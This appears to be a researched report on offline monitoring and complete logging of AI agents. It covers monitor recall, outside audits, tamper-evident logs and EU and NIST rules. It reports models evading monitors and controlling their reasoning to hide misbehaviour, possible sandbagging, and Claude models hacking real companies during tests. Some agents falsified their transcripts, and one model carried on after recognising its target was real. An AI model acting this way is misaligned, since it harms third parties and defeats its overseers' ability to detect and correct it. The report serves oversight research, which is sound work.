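The measure that matters for safety is end-to-end recall, the share of all violations that lead to an appropriate human response. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a fellowship study from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examined what companies publish about monitors that read internal agents' transcripts after the agents have acted. It found such information from only Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that outsiders could not use it to judge how well either company's monitoring works overall.

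Anthropic tests its monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful actions a misaligned model might take. It reports how often the monitors flag these attacks, but not how many pass later filters and reach a human reviewer. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' runs. Its monitor flags 95% of the attacks in those runs, later filters keep 80% of the flagged attacks, and human reviewers recognise 75% of the ones they see. The end-to-end recall, or the share of all attacks that reviewers recognise, is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75, or about 51%. If the company published only the 95%, the figure would be accurate, but the company would still miss about half of the attacks.

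OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees independently reported. GovAI objects that this is a low bar if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose there are 100 violations and employees report the 20 most obvious ones. A monitor that catches those 20 and only ten of the other 80 would flag everything the employees reported but have a recall of 30%.

GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

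- the share of model output they monitor in each kind of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

Its fifth recommendation is to make synthetic attacks resemble those a real model might attempt, because the detection figures are of little use otherwise. A monitor may easily catch an agent that writes in its reasoning that it is about to delete a database, but miss one that describes the deletion as routine maintenance.

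OpenAI's October announcement fills only part of this gap. It gives response times and the kinds of work the company monitors, but no numerical detection rates, according to Diario TI. OpenAI does report that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on Terra and Luna, two other models in the same family. It acknowledges that Sol had an advantage because the company had optimised the monitor's instructions for that model.

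### What outside reviewers found

For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR got access to internal models and non-public information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June summarises the results. The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and someone determined could disable or fool them. But METR thinks this would have been very hard for the models of the time. A METR researcher managed it at Anthropic, though monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

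METR and Redwood Research then examined OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They estimated that about 10% of the internal coding traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unread between May and July, Diario TI reports. In March, OpenAI had put its coverage at 99.9%. The two figures cover different months and may count traffic differently, so the March figure was not necessarily wrong. But without the later check, an auditor might have gone on assuming that the monitor read almost everything.

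The effect of leaving 10% of the traffic unread depends on how many violations occur there. A monitor with a recall of 80% on the traffic it reads would catch 72% of all violations if they were equally common in the unread traffic, but only 40% if half of them occurred there.

The review covered the system as it was before its expansion. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the public summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report that the public has not seen. The company initially told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they did not verify this. METR corrected its account on 29 October because one fix was still in progress.

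### Accuracy and cost

Companies mostly don't disclose their monitors' recall and false-alarm rates, but published experiments report such rates. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) compared a monitor that examines every action with one that examines only actions selected by simple rules. An AI model had refined those rules and the monitor's instructions on other runs. The test used recordings of older agents doing office tasks, with 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's results, shows what the precision would be if only 1% of runs were unsafe.

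| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Tokens per run | Precision at 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 | 7% |
| Selected actions, before refinement | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 | 3% |
| Selected actions, after refinement | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 | 11% |

The refined method used 69% fewer tokens than examining every action and raised half as many false alarms. It also had lower recall, though the difference may be partly due to chance. Examining every action caught ten unsafe runs that the refined method missed, while the refined method caught three that the other missed. If the two methods were equally good at catching unsafe runs, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

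Both recall figures may be too high for another reason. The company that provides the monitor's model sometimes refused to process a transcript, usually because it contained harmful content. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. In one case, the request went through after they removed the word "silently" from the agent's task. Fourteen of the refined method's 59 detections depended on refusals alone. Without them, its recall would be at least 55.6%, compared with at least 64.2% for examining every action.

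Accuracy also varied between sets of runs. The refined method's recall was 95% on the runs used to refine it, 78% on a second set and 73% on the final test. Its false-alarm rates on the same three sets were 7.5%, 24.2% and 5.9%. A company that measured its monitor only on the first set would overestimate how much it catches on other runs. The researchers also excluded runs whose two existing safety labels disagreed, so the results do not cover many of the borderline cases that come up in real use.

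In two simulated multi-agent systems, both methods caught all ten attacks and raised no false alarms in ten harmless runs. But catching all ten attacks is also consistent with a recall of only 74%. Selecting actions reduced the number of tokens by more than 80%.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead used HarnessAudit, which checks an agent's tool calls, data access and messages against rules written in advance for each task. They tested ten agent setups on 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance and healthcare. Agents could give a correct, harmless-looking answer after using data they had no permission to see, so checking only the final answer would have missed the violation. Violations accumulated as runs got longer, and the risk varied with the field, the type of task and the agent's role.

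Rules this specific leave less to an AI model's judgement, but they take a lot of human work. Tasks averaged 55 entries each, listing which tools each agent could use, and two or three people reviewed every task. An online shop could write such rules for refunds, but it would be almost impossible to write them for every request a general assistant might receive. The shop would also still need another way to find violations that its rules did not anticipate.

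### When written reasoning reveals less

METR concluded from its work in early 2026 that reading models' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models had to write it out to solve hard tasks. But OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Astra was also better at controlling its reasoning when instructed to. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%.

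The monitors OpenAI uses in practice are harder to evade because they check an agent's actions as well as its reasoning. Harmful actions such as deleting a database leave evidence even if the agent never writes down its plan. But Astra evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in some sabotage tests. OpenAI also thinks it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly trying to do badly on a test, because the only visible action may be a wrong answer.

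OpenAI warns that if later models continue this trend, it will soon have much less confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. A measured violation rate could then fall simply because the monitors miss more violations.

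## What changes when every action is logged?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Within a day, it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

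In each case, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name instead. It did so in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application.

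The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and nobody had noticed any of them. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner whose test environment it was using, knew that the machines were online. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions either. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, found it concerning that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Anthropic found the incidents in stored transcripts, but only after someone decided to search them.

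### What a sample would have missed

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The table gives the chance that an auditor reading transcripts at random would have found them, assuming she recognised every break-in she came across.

| Transcripts read | Chance of finding at least one affected run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 1 in 700,000 |
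| 10,000 | 36% | 1 in 780 |
| 55,400 | 95% | 13% |
| 137,400 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Finding one affected run would probably have prompted a wider search, so an auditor would not have needed to find all three incidents by chance. But to have a 95% chance of finding even one affected run, she would have had to read 39% of the transcripts. She could have read far fewer if she had sampled only the tests that were wrongly connected to the internet, but nobody knew that any tests were connected.

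### Why three was a minimum

Anthropic's review had left out some of the tests. On 9 September, the company disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. The first known incident therefore happened three months earlier than Anthropic had thought in July.

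In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. According to *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026), from the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic said it had felt pressure to publish quickly and had accepted Claude's account of its search without enough other evidence.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

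The wider search makes it much less likely that Anthropic has missed another serious break-in, but it does not rule one out. Claude reviewed only about 2% of the 481 million transcripts, so it would not have seen a break-in that showed none of the signs the initial scan looked for. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents before it ran the search, so finding them again is weak evidence that the search would catch an unfamiliar kind of break-in.

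### What a complete log adds

A complete log records every action by every agent in scope, with enough context to judge each action, and is stored where the agents cannot alter it. With such a log, an auditor can count how often something happened instead of estimating it from a sample. A random sample of 1,000 of the shop's 100,000 runs would include only about 20 of the 2,000 with administrator rights, whereas the log contains them all. If she finds violations in 100 of the 2,000, the rate for that period is exactly 5%, provided she has judged every run correctly. She can also calculate rates for much smaller groups, such as privileged runs at night.

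She can check the denominator too. If the shop's managers have counted delivery notices as runs, she can remove them and recalculate the rate. Anthropic's six affected runs make up 0.004% of the 141,006 it reviewed. But all the incidents happened in one partner's tests, where the machines were online when they should not have been, so the rate among those tests must have been higher. Anthropic's post does not give the number of such tests, but someone with the logs could count them.

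People can also use old logs to answer new questions. In April, people reading the hacking tests mainly wanted to know how capable the models were. If Anthropic had kept only the scores and a few example transcripts, it could not have gone back in July to look for break-ins.

Complete logs also let an auditor follow a case from one agent to another. Suppose one agent takes a customer's complaint about a laptop and passes it to a second agent, which pays the refund. If the auditor samples 1% of each agent's runs independently, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting both runs from any given case. She might see an excessive refund without learning that the first agent had misreported the laptop's price.

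### What a complete log leaves open

An auditor can misjudge an agent's runs even when the log is complete, and so can an AI monitor that reads the log for her.

Complete logs also don't remove chance differences between shops. If they show two violations in one shop's 400 runs and seven in another's, the counts are exact, and the auditor can use them to decide which customers to compensate. But to predict which shop will do worse next month, she still needs the same statistical tests.

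Anthropic faced this problem when it compared three of its models. Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs but carried on. The newest model stopped when it reached that conclusion. Newer models may behave better, but the newest model had only one affected run, and Anthropic warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

A log also records only what the agent did under the conditions it had. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently if its instructions had said that it had internet access. Finding out would require rerunning the tests with different instructions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the American standards agency, pointed out that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard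 to reproduce.

### Recording every run, and all of it

Some logs let an auditor establish much more than others. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that an auditor must be able to determine what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. An auditor who cannot determine all five will reach an incomplete or unreliable verdict. The records must also exist when the auditor looks for them, and the auditor must have permission to read them.

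If some runs go unrecorded, any violations in them seem not to have happened. The same applies to missing parts of a run. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, rewrites it after a policy check blocks it, and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way round the check.

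She also cannot tell from a gap in the log whether nothing happened or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run, so that a start without an end would reveal missing entries. To find runs missing from the log altogether, she needs a separate source, such as the bank's payment records or, for agents under test, the traffic through a network gateway. Anthropic acknowledges that a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs could have revealed its problem sooner.

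### Storage that agents cannot alter

An agent that can edit its own log can remove evidence of a violation. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified entries in their transcripts. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection for logs. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the next, the system only accepts new entries and does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones.

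The third level links the entries with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an agent changes a $400 refund to $40 in entry 50, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in entry 51.

However, an agent that controls the whole log could change entry 50 and then recalculate every later hash. At the highest level, the logging system therefore also signs the entries with a secret key, and outsiders can verify the signatures without trusting the company's system. This works only if the agents cannot get the key. Even then, a signature proves only that nobody has changed an entry since the system signed it. The entry could still be false, for example because an agent fed the logging program false information, and the system could have failed to record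 other events.

Nian and colleagues found only two earlier approaches, among those they surveyed, that protected records in a way that reveals tampering.

### Enough context to judge an action

Even a log of every action may not show whether an agent followed a rule. Suppose the refund agent paid more than $100 in 500 of 10,000 runs, and the log records the amounts but not the staff approvals. The violation rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5%, depending on how many of those payments had approval. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable and prove that if a rule depends on information the log never records, no number of entries can establish whether an agent followed the rule.

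Context can also change what an action means. Mythos 5 released malware to the public after persuading itself that its environment was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, and it had written in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". A record of the upload alone would suggest that the release was deliberate. Anthropic still considers the behaviour less than ideal, but a developer would respond differently to a model that had misjudged its surroundings than to one that meant to harm strangers.

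Transcripts leave out much of the context an auditor needs. This includes the policy in force, the agent's permissions, the exact model version and, in Anthropic's case, the actual network settings, which the instructions in the transcripts described incorrectly. Participants in NIST's workshop recommended keeping detailed records of models, data sources, identities and outside suppliers.

### Knowing which agent acted for whom

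If ten agents share one account, the log shows that the account was used to pay a refund, but not which agent paid it. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, with permissions that expire and that the agent cannot pass on. It notes that this is hard when a system creates agents for a single task and deletes them soon afterwards, because giving them permanent credentials is impractical.

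The auditor also needs to know which agents and people were behind each action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to a second agent, which uses an outside company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. If the log identifies only the second agent, the auditor might recommend restricting it, although the fault lay in the task it was given. Recording these connections is still difficult. The logging program that Nian and colleagues tested recorded the agent that carried out each action, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

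### Keeping records long enough

Anthropic identified its January incident in August. A company that deleted its logs after six months would already have lost the evidence.

Harmful actions by AI agents often go undisclosed for months. By the end of October 2026, the security company Manifold had catalogued 59 publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The catalogue leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered or reported.

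Operators can retain logs without keeping them all in a fast, expensive database. FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage* explains that American federal agencies must keep their security logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. One purpose is to let analysts check old activity when they learn of a new sign of an attack. These rules cover computer security in general, but the same reasoning applies to AI agents.

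### Letting an outsider read them

If only the company can read its logs, it also decides which violations become public. Published accounts are a poor substitute for access to the logs because they often omit important details. Manifold found that only 12% of the incidents in its catalogue had a record of the exact model and version involved, and only 24% had a full account of the cause.

Anthropic has agreed to give METR broad access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Outside researchers had only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Transcripts from other periods could let METR check how often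 the same models behaved well in similar conditions. Preparing for the arrangement exposed the gap in Anthropic's July search before METR had reported anything.

### When the log has gone

Nian and colleagues also tested how much an auditor can reconstruct without a log. Their method slightly shifts each agent's word choices as it writes, in a pattern that depends on a secret key, so someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

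The attribution method that Nian and colleagues tested did much worse when they removed every identifier from the text, naming the right agent in only 21% to 24% of cases. Other methods reached at most about 4%, but even the better result is too inaccurate for an auditor to hold anyone responsible. The method also has to be in place before the agents start writing, and it can only identify which agent wrote a text. It might establish which agent drafted a message about a refund, but not whether the refund was paid. The researchers therefore do not regard it as a substitute for logging.

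### The cost of recording and reading

Recording every action need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against a set of rules, and writes a signed and hash-linked record. They report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with 99% of calls delayed by less than about 23 milliseconds. A refund run with eight actions would typically take an extra 0.07 seconds, while an AI model often takes one to 30 seconds to produce a single response.

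Aegis can also block actions. In a test, it stopped all 48 attacks but raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If that rate held for the refund agent's 80,000 actions a month, about 960 harmless ones would be blocked or held for review. A shop that wants only a record could log these actions without blocking them. The researchers selected the attacks and developed the tools they tested. They acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case and that they have not yet done a complete audit of a working system.

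Logging every action adds cost as well as delay. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that storing and processing a record of every reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for a bank. Other companies would also hold much of the data, and they do not share it.

Reading a log is likely to cost more than storing it if the log is mostly text. Suppose each transcript is 50,000 tokens, or roughly 200 kilobytes. A million transcripts would take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. But an AI monitor would have to process 50 billion tokens to read them all once, which would cost $50,000 at $1 per million tokens. Logs that include images, large files or copies of databases would take up much more space.

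Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording and monitoring high-risk agents more closely than, for example, an agent that summarises meetings. They point out that network security firms often log only one in every 1,000 packets. That rate may be good enough for measuring traffic, but not for finding rare violations. If Anthropic had stored one run in 1,000, there would have been a 99.4% chance that it kept none of the six runs in which Claude broke into real systems.

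A company can safely cut back more on reading transcripts than on recording them, because it can read a stored transcript later. Anthropic took this approach with filters that check its models' output for forbidden content. Srikumar and Nguyen report that it cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive one only on what looked risky. For agents, a company could keep a short record of every action, with the time, tool, amount and permissions, and store the full text for longer only where the stakes are high. It would then be unable to check some rules in the low-risk runs.

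### Privacy

The details that let an auditor judge a run can also expose private information about the people involved. A refund transcript may include a customer's address, bank details and complaint about a medical product. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may target the logs, so companies have to protect them separately. European data protection law also requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need, and Nian and colleagues concede that complete logs can conflict with this requirement. They suggest measures such as removing sensitive details and restricting access, but have not established which of these would leave the logs good enough for an audit.

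Some privacy measures limit an auditor only slightly. If the shop replaced each customer's name with a random code and stored the key elsewhere, she could still see that the agent had refused the same person four times, without knowing who it was. Removing the messages themselves would limit her much more, because she could no longer check whether the agent treated speakers of some dialects worse than others.

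Some business customers do not want an AI company to keep any of their data. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026, which combines keeping no customer data with automated monitoring for misuse. Monitoring can catch some misuse as it happens, but without transcripts, nobody can later check what the monitor missed or search for a kind of violation that was unknown at the time. A customer could solve this by keeping a complete log on its own computers and letting an auditor read it there.

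### A European database of moderation decisions

The European Union already collects individual records on a very large scale, though for social media posts rather than AI agents. Since September 2023, its Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to submit a record to a public database each time they decide to remove or restrict content. The platforms also publish summary reports on their moderation.

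Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared the two in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023). They examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. Outsiders could not have made this comparison without the individual records.

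If a database and a report disagree, either something is wrong or the two count differently, but the disagreement doesn't show which is right. The database also leaves out the text of the posts, so researchers can count how many a platform removed for hate speech but can't judge whether the removals were justified. It doesn't list the posts that a platform decided to leave up, either. The equivalent for the refund agent would be a list of refused refunds without the customers' messages. An auditor could use it to help check the shop's count of refusals, but it would not include any excessive refunds.

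### Financial audits of every transaction

Financial auditors can use software to test every transaction in an account instead of a sample. Suppose a program compares each of the online shop's 100,000 refunds with an order, a return and, where necessary, an approval, and finds 2,000 that do not match. Many will have harmless explanations, such as a return that staff recorded under the wrong order number, so the auditor has to investigate them. If she has time for only 200, she is sampling again, but from a group much more likely to contain violations.

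The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, amended its standards in 2024 to cover this kind of analysis. The amendments set out what auditors should consider when they investigate items that software flags, and require them to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and passed to them.

Testing every transaction works well for rules that a program can check, such as a $100 limit. But it will pass a refund if somebody has forged the matching order, return and approval. It also cannot check whether an agent misled a customer about her rights, because that requires reading the conversation. An auditor could therefore test every refund for its amount and approval, and read a random sample of the conversations.

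### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit legal duty to keep logs. Bengio and colleagues quote Article 12 as requiring high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Companies that provide these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months under Article 19, and organisations that use the systems must do the same under Article 26(6). Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods.

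These duties do not apply yet. They belong to a set of rules for high-risk systems, the first of which were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reported that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

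The articles will not guarantee a complete log even once they apply. Article 12 requires logging of events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, not every action, and it does not mention protection against tampering. A customer service agent that only handles refunds would probably not count as high-risk. The Act also largely exempts testing before a system reaches the market, so its logging duties would probably not have covered the hacking tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real systems.

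On 16 October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI.) One practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The agencies also advise checking that logging and monitoring work before restarting agents after an incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

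Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, a secondhand account in Arabic, adds that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, trusted timestamps and a record of actions an agent attempted but a safeguard blocked. That record of blocked actions would help an auditor distinguish an agent that never tries to exceed its limits from one that often tries and is stopped each time.

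The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that bypass the operator's limits or oversight. The agencies do not count cases where an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. An auditor therefore needs to know what the agent read as well as what it did. An auditor who has only a log of the agent's actions cannot tell whether it broke into a server on its own initiative or on an attacker's instructions.
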